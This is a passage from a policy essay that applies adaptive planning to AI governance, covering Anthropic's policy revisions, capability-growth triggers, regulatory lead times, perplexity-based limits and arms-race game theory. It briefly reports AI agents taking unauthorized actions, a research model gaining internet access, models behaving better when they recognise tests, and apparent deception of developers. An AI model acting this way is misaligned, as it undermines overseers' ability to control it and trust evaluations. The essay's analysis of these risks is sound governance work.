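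Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold less than nine months after it stopped requiring a pause at that point. Under the current policy, reaching the threshold obliges the company to pursue goals it has set for itself, such as keeping central records of its AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour. The timing is what one would expect if the old consequences had discouraged such declarations. But this is only one case, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose risks regardless of its safety policy.

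Letting someone else judge the threshold would weaken the incentive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the question with access to Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, against a threshold of 2. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Disagreement is unsurprising when the estimate is within 2% of the threshold, and would probably have arisen without any commercial pressure.

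Outside review has limits too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study published on the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. Readers can therefore see the evaluators' conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

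### What replaced the pause

The latest version of the policy appears to be 3.3, in effect since 26 May 2026. Like version 3.0, it separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger requirements, such as protecting model weights from theft by states, are now recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

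The most concrete new element is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one of them, a method for finding "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The method had to match the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October 2026.

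These goals are ordinary milestones, so Anthropic has moved from triggers towards a dated roadmap, the opposite of what DAPP recommends. Dated goals are easier to check than an ambiguous capability, and a company is more likely to work towards something it can achieve. But a safeguard that arrives on its planned date may still be too late if the models improve faster than expected. Without a promise to pause, the lead time matters again, and the company has to estimate it.

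Anthropic did delay a model later that year. In November its chief executive called for slower development but still rejected a general pause (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and put off the main phase of training from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then.

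Anthropic's decision to delay training because its safeguards are not good enough is what its old policy promised. As recently as June, the company argued that a pause by a single company would mainly change who leads the field (Quartz, 2026). The delay weakens the fear that Anthropic would never slow down after dropping the promise. It also suggests that a short delay harms the company less than it had feared, since its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, though the essay announcing the delay also contained other news. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from Anthropic's current policy, and they can't tell when it should end, because the company has not published the standard its safeguards have to meet.

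Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Earlier pauses came after incidents, much as players in the Dutch river games waited for a flood before acting. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after three incidents involving its AI agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An incident is easier to agree on than a test score, but a company that waits for an incident acts only after its safeguards have failed.

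### A prepared switch or a rewritten objective

Critics of version 3.0 argue that Anthropic removed a trigger just as it began to constrain the company, and the dates support them. Anthropic dropped the lower research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out, and within nine months it had declared the higher one reached. Williams and Freund add that the company let people go on believing that its promise to pause was binding.

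Defenders say Anthropic revised its plan openly in response to evidence. The company published its reasons, changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, and kept its existing safeguards. Even the first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second extended this exception to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

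Williams and Freund first sided with the critics, then moved some way towards the defenders. They had never thought a pause likely. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used the escape clause, or dropped the promise and explained why. Using the clause would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. They think dropping the promise openly was better, but worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without the added transparency.

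In adaptive planning, a city can switch to a prepared policy to maintain its flood safety standard. If it accepts more frequent floods instead, it has changed its objective. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy mostly changed the objective. Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, but it now treats much of the work this would require as a task for the whole industry. The escape clause was closer to a prepared switch because it had a condition and called for an action. Anthropic was to make the case for regulation to the US government, but it rewrote the policy without invoking the clause.

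Rewriting an objective can still be right. The method allows for a full reassessment when an assumption behind the plan has clearly failed, and by 2026 several had. Tests had not settled whether a model was dangerous, thresholds had not prompted governments to act, and one company could not implement the higher safeguards alone. Keeping a promise that depended on all these assumptions would have been hard to justify. The literature therefore supports the defenders' view that the plan needed revision, but it also supports the critics' objections to the changes made.

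Anthropic had not listed these assumptions in advance as things to monitor, and it both judged and rewrote the thresholds that would have required it to pause. It did not replace the old trigger with a new one. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

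He would prefer governments to enforce the thresholds. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his proposal to block models that reach certain capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety and security. OpenAI published a similar proposal within hours, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Such a law would restore the link between reaching a threshold and delaying a model, but it would also restore developers' incentive to keep results below the threshold, unless someone else ran the tests.

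### Thresholds set in hindsight

Some critics think companies should already have paused. They propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, in which a company asks what thresholds it would have set several years ago and follows them now. In 2020, many people concerned about AI might have agreed to pause if a model appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done things that at least look like this. On this view, companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and the companies have put them in place. These critics argue that doubts about whether a model has crossed a threshold don't matter, because thresholds are meant to apply when a model looks potentially dangerous.

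The argument has merit, because people get used to each new capability, and a company that resets its thresholds every year can always place them slightly above its latest model. A written record makes that harder. But nobody wrote these thresholds in 2020, and a critic who chooses them now already knows which ones models have passed. A threshold from 2020 may also have been a poor guide to danger. Deception in an artificial test shows that a model can behave badly, but the harm it could do also depends on its abilities and on what its developers let it control. A pause until researchers agree could last indefinitely, because no safeguards have been prepared and nobody has been chosen to decide when they are good enough.

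The thresholds that companies did publish are a fairer test. Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which the company interpreted in much the same way as the one it declared in November. Anthropic did not think its newest model had reached the old threshold, which applied to individual models, but it expected future models to bring about the doubling. Before training such a model under the old policy, it would have had to finish a set of safeguards that it had never clearly defined. Otherwise, it would have had to pause or invoke the escape clause. Anthropic delayed the next model by at least six weeks.

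## When AI moves faster than the planned response

DAPP's developers recommend it when officials can carry out a measure quickly relative to how fast conditions change, and when the change shows up as a trend. In a river delta, the second condition is usually harder to meet because wet and dry years hide the trend. With AI, the trend is clear without decades of measurements, but the first condition is harder to meet because a government may take longer to respond than models take to become ten times as capable.

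### The lead-time rule under exponential growth

The river-mouth city's trigger was 36 centimetres of sea-level rise, or 60% of what its barrier could withstand. The city could wait that long because the sea rose by only a few millimetres each year. Some measures of AI capability double at fairly regular intervals instead. If a capability doubles every d months, the lead time is L months and detection takes D months, officials have to start when the capability reaches this share of the dangerous level:

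2^(−(L + D)/d)

The dangerous level is the tipping point, beyond which existing safeguards are no longer enough. For a response that takes 18 months, the trigger is:

| Capability doubles every | Trigger, with immediate detection | Trigger, if detection takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17% of the dangerous level | 12.5% |
| 4 months | 4% | 2.6% |
| 3 months | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Suppose, using an invented threshold, that models become dangerous when they can complete tasks that take a skilled person 1,000 hours, or about half a year of work. If the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, officials have to start when models can do about four weeks of work. If it doubles every three months, they have to start when models can do two days of work. Models at that level would still be harmless, as critics would point out.

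A wrong estimate of the doubling time can also delay the response. If officials assume seven months and the true figure is three, the capability will rise from 17% to 100% of the dangerous level in less than eight months, and the response will be about ten months late.

### Current rates of progress

METR measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The length at which the best model succeeded about half the time doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which is close to the first row of the table. METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

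At that rate, there are five doublings in 18 months, so the trigger would be at about 3% of the dangerous level. If a government decided today on a response that takes 18 months to implement, and the trend continued, the response would take effect when models could complete tasks that take about 32 working weeks.

Specialists have underestimated the pace too. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, the length of a working week. Less than two months later, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for a new model, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. METR has since added longer tasks to its tests.

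Jaffe and Sherburn, in *TasteVal* (October 2026), tested how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. The best models' compute efficiency at this has doubled about every three months since December 2025, even faster than the previous measure. Ten months of data cover only three or four doublings, a weak basis for projecting 18 months ahead.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

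A planner would want to know whether this is a new trend or a single jump. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that it could be a jump, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed research then produced results all at once in spring 2026. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which reports his concern, considers this possible but unlikely.

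Two other signposts, both indexes of general capability, show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures"). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, in three of its four measures. The fourth allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. A government that relied on a single signpost might have seen a sharp acceleration or none, depending on which one it picked.

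It might also have seen the acceleration late. The break in OpenAI's loss came in February, and OpenAI could see it at once, but the company published the data in November. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a nine-month detection delay would lower the trigger for an 18-month response from 3% of the dangerous level to about 0.6%.

The rate may keep rising if AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings at Anthropic in October. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty interval of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If a seven-month doubling time shortened by those factors, it would fall to between 5.4 and 2.3 months, and the trigger for an 18-month response would be between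 10% and 0.5% of the dangerous level. More access would not necessarily narrow this range, since METR reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret much of the confidential evidence.

### From a capability score to a danger

Researchers know the growth rate of the length of tasks AI models can complete more precisely than the length itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change a model's estimated task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the latest rate.

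For a single model, the uncertainty can be much larger. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for the model that surprised Cotra, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest growth rate, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes about 13 months. An official who had set a trigger at 20 hours could not have told whether the model had passed it.

Equal steps on this scale also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A series of fast doublings may therefore partly reflect an easy stretch of the scale.

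Another objection is that models perform worse in practice than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from general capability scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the latest rate. If danger depends on performance in messy real work, a government that relied on the estimates could act at least 18 months too early.

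That correction probably applies less to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can use an AI agent that fails fifty times before it succeeds, while a company needs one that gets most of its work right.

Danger may also rise much more suddenly than capability. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack 12% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 36%, and at 99%, to 82%. An official tracking only the per-step success rate would see a modest improvement from 90% to 99%, while the chance of a successful attack rose almost sevenfold.

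These problems grow with the distance between the trigger and the dangerous level. Suppose each doubling has a 10% chance of running into an obstacle that stops progress well short of danger. A trigger at 17% would then be a false alarm 24% of the time, compared with 38% for one at 4% and 47% for one at 1.6%. (If obstacles depended on time instead, the three triggers would give false alarms equally often, because each comes 18 months ahead.) A very early trigger is also harder to place, because the people who set it have to guess what a model dozens of times more capable than any they have tested could do.

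### How long responses take

The most recent American AI laws give an idea of how long governments need. The last column of this table shows how much longer the tasks that models can complete become in the meantime, at a doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Response | Time from decision to effect | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system for stopping a job's output | 35 seconds | None |
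| California's SB 53 | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, first requirements | 5–6 months | About 3 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | 12 months | 10 times |
| Illinois's SB 315, outside audits | 17–18 months | About 30 times |
| SAFE AI Act (federal draft), most measures | 18 months | 32 times |

For the state laws, the lead time starts when the governor signs. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but its annual audits don't begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The 18-month lead time would start only after Congress passed it.

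Passing a law also takes time. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed an amended version six months later. The delay from that vote to the law taking effect on 1 January 2027 is about 18 months, not counting the time legislators spent drafting it.

Companies can act much faster. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

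The 35 seconds don't include noticing the problem or deciding to give the order, which may take far longer. Still, the example shows that the response itself can be almost immediate when one organisation controls the switch. OpenAI can stop its own computers without anyone else's consent, whereas a legislature has to find a majority, create an office, hire staff and give companies time to comply. But OpenAI's switch has no effect on models outside the company, including open-weight models that other developers have already published.

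Measures inside a single company therefore meet DAPP's first condition, but new laws mostly do not. The remaining choices are to respond faster, to rely on measures that need no trigger, or to slow AI progress.

### Authorising the response in advance

Most of the response time in the table passes before anyone is allowed to act. Once New York's law is in force, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A legislature could shorten the delay by putting the powers and staff in place now, leaving only the decision to use them for later. If that cut an 18-month response to three months, the trigger would rise from 3% to 56% of the dangerous level at the most recent rate, almost as high as the river-mouth city's.

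Officials who have rehearsed an emergency tend to want preparations in place beforehand. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND crisis exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which participants wanted a way to analyse AI and cyber incidents rapidly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. The exercises show what people felt they lacked in a simulated crisis, but they can't show that a plan written in advance would have been the right one.

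A plan written early may well be wrong. For example, a prepared rule that covered only the size of a training run would miss models that improve in other ways. Xavier discusses the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which governments that act too early may entrench weak or badly designed measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

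Broad powers stay useful for longer than narrow ones, but they are easier to abuse. If a government can stop any AI system it considers dangerous, it could use that power to punish a company that had offended a minister. Legislators could reduce this risk by authorising short delays that expire unless a court or the legislature renews them. Officials could then act on weaker signals, because mistakenly delaying a new model for a short time does far less harm than mistakenly banning it for good, although the difference shrinks with repeated renewals.

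### Measures that help on every path

Some measures are worth taking however AI develops, so officials don't need to wait for a trigger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), written for RAND, proposes a strategy of this kind for the United States. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race towards it is dangerous. States race because they expect whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and that expectation could lead to war.

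Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow progress. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. Enabling actions are based on similar reasoning.

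*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also published by RAND, makes an economic case for resilience. Jackson expects accidents involving AI to become a normal feature of complex systems, so a country's gain from AI will be the benefits minus the cost of the accidents. He uses invented figures to show how a slower country could gain more. Country A adopts advanced AI two years before Country B, and each earns $100 billion a year from it after adoption. Accidents cost A $40 billion a year, but cost B, which is better prepared, only $20 billion. B's total gain overtakes A's eight years after A adopts the technology.

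The argument depends on those eight years. If the first country to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, B may never have the chance to catch up. Jackson's scenarios mostly fall between radical abundance and extinction, where the case for resilience is most convincing. Backup power and manual controls help a hospital survive a failed AI agent or a cyberattack, but they would do little against an AI that people could no longer control.

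Resilience also takes time to build. A water company can start replacing vulnerable equipment today, without waiting for a trigger, but it may need years to finish, and attackers' tools will improve in the meantime. Cost is another limitation, since a measure can help in every future and still be poor value in most of them. An official with a limited budget still has to decide how much resilience to buy, and that decision depends partly on how fast AI is likely to advance.

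### Slowing progress to lengthen the warning

Governments and companies can also slow the development of AI itself. In the essay announcing Anthropic's delayed training run, Amodei proposed a law that would, among other things, require the leading developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every six months, and each generation can complete tasks four times as long as the last. Task length then doubles every three months. If the wait adds its full length to each cycle, the effect on an 18-month response and a three-month response is:

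| Wait | Doubling time | Trigger for an 18-month response | Trigger for a 3-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1.6% | 50% |
| 60 days | 4 months | 4% | 59% |
| 90 days | 4.5 months | 6% | 63% |

The wait helps, but responding faster helps far more. A government that needs 18 months to respond would still have to start at 6% of the dangerous level. It could wait until 50% only if the doubling time were 18 months, which would require a much larger slowdown than Amodei suggests.

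During the pause between generations, evaluators could also test the stronger model before it influences its successor, and a company could finish any safeguard that takes less than two or three months.

The wait might delay progress by less than its full length. The proposal restricts what the new model may work on, so human researchers and older models could continue. Lorica (2026) describes a similar problem with limits on pretraining in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Companies could use the time to find better training methods, and might then advance faster than before when the limit ended. If gw is right about OpenAI, something like this has already happened without any rule, when two years of slow pretraining progress ended in a sudden improvement.

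Slower development also delays whatever good the models would do, such as finding drugs or repairing software. The delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the extra time. If no evaluator tests the model and no company improves its safeguards during a 90-day wait, the wait only postpones the danger.

Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The wait would then last as long as the response takes, rather than a fixed period. Developers disagree about whether pretraining loss is a suitable measure for such limits, and any rule of this kind depends on rivals following it.

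### Jumps that no trend predicts

The lead-time rule assumes that capability will reach the trigger before it reaches the dangerous level. A new method or a much larger model can take it past both at once. Lorica points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. An official who monitored only the loss would have had no warning of the jump. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, so even with a smooth loss curve, planners may not be able to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive.

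One precaution is to divide the trigger by the largest plausible jump in capability between tests. If a new model might be four times as capable as the last one tested, a trigger at 56% of the dangerous level has to come down to 14%. But this brings back the false alarms that the shorter response had removed, and somebody still has to guess the size of the jump.

Developers can make some jumps smaller by testing a model at intervals while they train it. They can also keep it contained until the tests are finished, as OpenAI now does by running its most advanced training without live internet access. Containment works without a forecast because it is already in place when the jump comes. Outside evaluators who see only released models are in a weaker position, because a model is already in use by the time they can measure a jump. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,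 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of November 2026, covers only released models.

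## Rivals and others who respond to the plan

Rival states, regulated companies and attackers can find out what would trigger a response under an AI plan and adjust their behaviour. Sometimes the models under test can respond too. The river-mouth city does not have this problem, because its plan does not affect how fast the sea rises.

### Conditions that depend on the plan

The formula for the sell-by date treats the changing condition as a function of time alone. If other people respond to the plan, the condition depends on the plan as well as on time. Publishing a trigger may then change when the condition reaches it, or whether it does. The planner can't calculate a sell-by date until she works out how others will respond, and running thousands of scenarios won't help if none of them includes those responses.

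Water managers face a milder version of this problem. Farmers may plant crops that need more water once the government stores more of it. When upstream towns raise their dikes, more floodwater flows downstream, and voters may turn against a policy once they see what it costs. Haasnoot and colleagues describe policymaking as part of the storyline, because each policy changes the future that the next one must deal with. Their method can take people's responses into account because its monitoring scheme, adopted from Adaptive Policymaking, also covers other people's actions and changing preferences.

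Farmers who respond to a water policy by using more water are not trying to mislead the hydrologists, and the change is usually gradual and shows up in their ordinary measurements. An AI company that expects regulators to delay its next model, however, may profit if the regulators misjudge that model. Some people in a river delta also profit when a policy fails, such as a landowner who builds just before a ban, but more people in AI have this incentive, and they control many of the measurements.

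### Hidden signals

If everyone involved gains from secrecy, officials may not see a signpost until it is already time to act. They then have to prepare for a wide range of futures without knowing which preparations they will need.

Computing power is an example. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed far higher figures. The training limit in the cyberattack example was 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times as much. An official who relied on outside estimates could have wrongly believed that such a limit constrained these models. Anthropic disclosed the figure in December, after releasing the models.

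Companies have an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's pretraining loss shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. He published it anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. A planner can't count on every company making the same choice, and companies with the most to hide are the least likely to publish such information.

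Attackers hide their identity. In the RAND crisis exercises, Smith and colleagues presented players with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin, and the players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent outside human control. If a plan's trigger were defined as "one serious cyberattack", officials would therefore know that they had to act but not which prepared action to start. An attacker who could pass for someone else might even steer them towards the response it wanted.

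### The dispute over perplexity

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about a signpost that companies could game. On 30 November, a week after Pachocki suggested common limits, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would require companies to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

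Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i in a text of N words, its perplexity is:

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

The expression inside the brackets is the pretraining loss, so the two measures carry the same information. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a limit would forbid models whose perplexity is too low.

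Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or the penalty for breaking the rules. In DAPP terms, the proposal has a signpost and a type of response but no trigger yet.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Faisal gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index:

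| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of the gains at constant loss came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that loss can be used to estimate roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

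A company that responded to the limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning would obey the rule and still make its models more capable, possibly by a less safe method. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

Outright cheating is possible too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity is infinite, which is the worst possible score.

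Anyone would notice that trick, but a smaller one might go unnoticed. Suppose a developer divides the model's probability for one word in every hundred by 22,000. The average loss rises by ln(22,000)/100, or about 0.1, and the perplexity rises by about 11%. The model has lost almost nothing, because a little further training would restore the missing words.

Larsen and his co-authors want technical auditors to read the training code and data and to try to bring out any ability a company has concealed. They admit that it would sometimes be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several words at once, or to change how it splits text into pieces, and either could affect the measured perplexity.

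Like Lorica, they worry about a burst of progress when a limit ends, and they add that someone could steal the unused methods before then. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect auditors to catch the worst gaming and think the standard could improve with use. They think stored-up progress makes a limit harmful only if the later burst outweighs the time gained.

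The two companies disagree less than they appear to. Kaplan's strongest examples are evidence against limits based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan accepts coordination but wants other measures. Each company also knows better than outsiders which measure would restrict its rival more, which is a reason to let someone else choose the measure.

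### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models. If a model also behaves better when it recognises a test, required outside testing can fail unnoticed, because officials would see the same reassuring results whether or not the model behaves well outside tests.

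### Staying below a trigger or rushing past it

Suppose the river-mouth city announces that it will ban building on the land for its barrier once the sea has risen 36 centimetres. Landowners who had no plans to build now have a reason to do so before then. By publishing the trigger, the city may end up with more houses on that land than if it had said nothing. It would have done better to reserve the land at once.

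AI developers could respond in the same way to a rule that delays the publication of open-weight models above a certain capability. A company with a model nearly ready would have a reason to publish before the rule took effect. A state might also respond to a rival's trigger. If country A announces that it will pause at a given capability, country B learns how far it has to go to take the lead, and may decide to race even if it had previously given up hope of catching A.

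Other companies would stop just short of the trigger. That is fine if the trigger measures the danger itself, because a limit is meant to keep developers below a dangerous level. But if it measures something that doesn't reliably track the danger, such as perplexity, models could become more dangerous for years without setting off the prepared response.

Officials could keep the trigger's exact value secret, or let it vary at random within a published range. Developers could not aim for a precise number, but the public could not check whether officials had kept to their plan. A secret trigger also can't reassure a rival, who needs to know what the planner will do.

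### Why an open option can make a rival race

DAPP treats keeping options open as an advantage, but the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving options up. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can no longer retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire may decide not to attack.

Suppose countries A and B each have to choose between holding back dangerous AI and racing to build it. B chooses first, and A sees the choice before making its own. The payoffs are invented:

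| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A races** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Suppose A's plan is to hold back for now and reconsider as conditions change. If B holds back, A can then race and get 8 instead of 6, which leaves B with 1. B foresees this and races. A races too, and both get 3.

Now suppose A binds itself to hold back if B does and to race if B races. B can get 6 by holding back or 3 by racing, so it holds back and both get 6. A has doubled its payoff by giving up an option it would have been tempted to use.

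The promise has to be binding, since A still prefers 8 to 6 once B has held back. A penalty for breaking it would have to exceed 2. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this approach "tying hands". They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and find two obstacles that also apply to a promise to hold back.

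One obstacle is that the temptation to race may grow. If racing alone came to be worth 20 instead of 8, the penalty would have to exceed 14. Ordinary embarrassment is unlikely to be enough, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country. The other obstacle is that governments change, so B may trust A's current president and still fear the next one.

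Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for a country to break its promises. In DAPP terms, this is deliberate lock-in. Water planners try to avoid lock-in, but here losing the option reassures the other side. Patell and Guest add that the reassurance need not be perfect. An adversary who is unsure whether AI could give anyone decisive power needs less reassurance, and a promise may only have to last until the balance of power changes.

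The case against flexibility depends on the table's value of 8 for racing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But if a country that raced alone would probably lose control of its own AI, racing alone might be worth only 5. A would then hold back whenever B did, even without promising to, so B could safely hold back first. People who think superintelligence would be uncontrollable therefore have less reason to fear an adaptive plan, as long as the rival government agrees about the danger.

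### When a rigid promise does worse

If A promises to hold back no matter what B does, B races and gets 8, while A gets 1, less than the 3 it would have got without the promise. Anthropic's old commitment to pause came close to this kind of promise, except that it had an escape clause.

A conditional promise also has little effect if B can race in secret without a reasonable chance of being caught. Suppose A detects secret racing with probability p and then races too. B gets 3 if A finds out and 8 if it doesn't, for an average of 8 − 5p. Holding back gives B 6, so it is the better choice only if p is above 40%.

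New information can also make a promise regrettable. Suppose there is a chance s that the AI proves safe, in which case each country would get 10 by going ahead. If neither makes a promise, both race before they know the answer and get 3 + 7s on average. A promise that neither can escape gives them 6. The promise is better only if s is below 3/7, or about 43%:

| Policy | AI proves safe with 25% probability | AI proves safe with 60% probability |
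|---|---|---|
| No promise | 4.75 | 7.2 |
| Promise with no way out | 6 | 6 |
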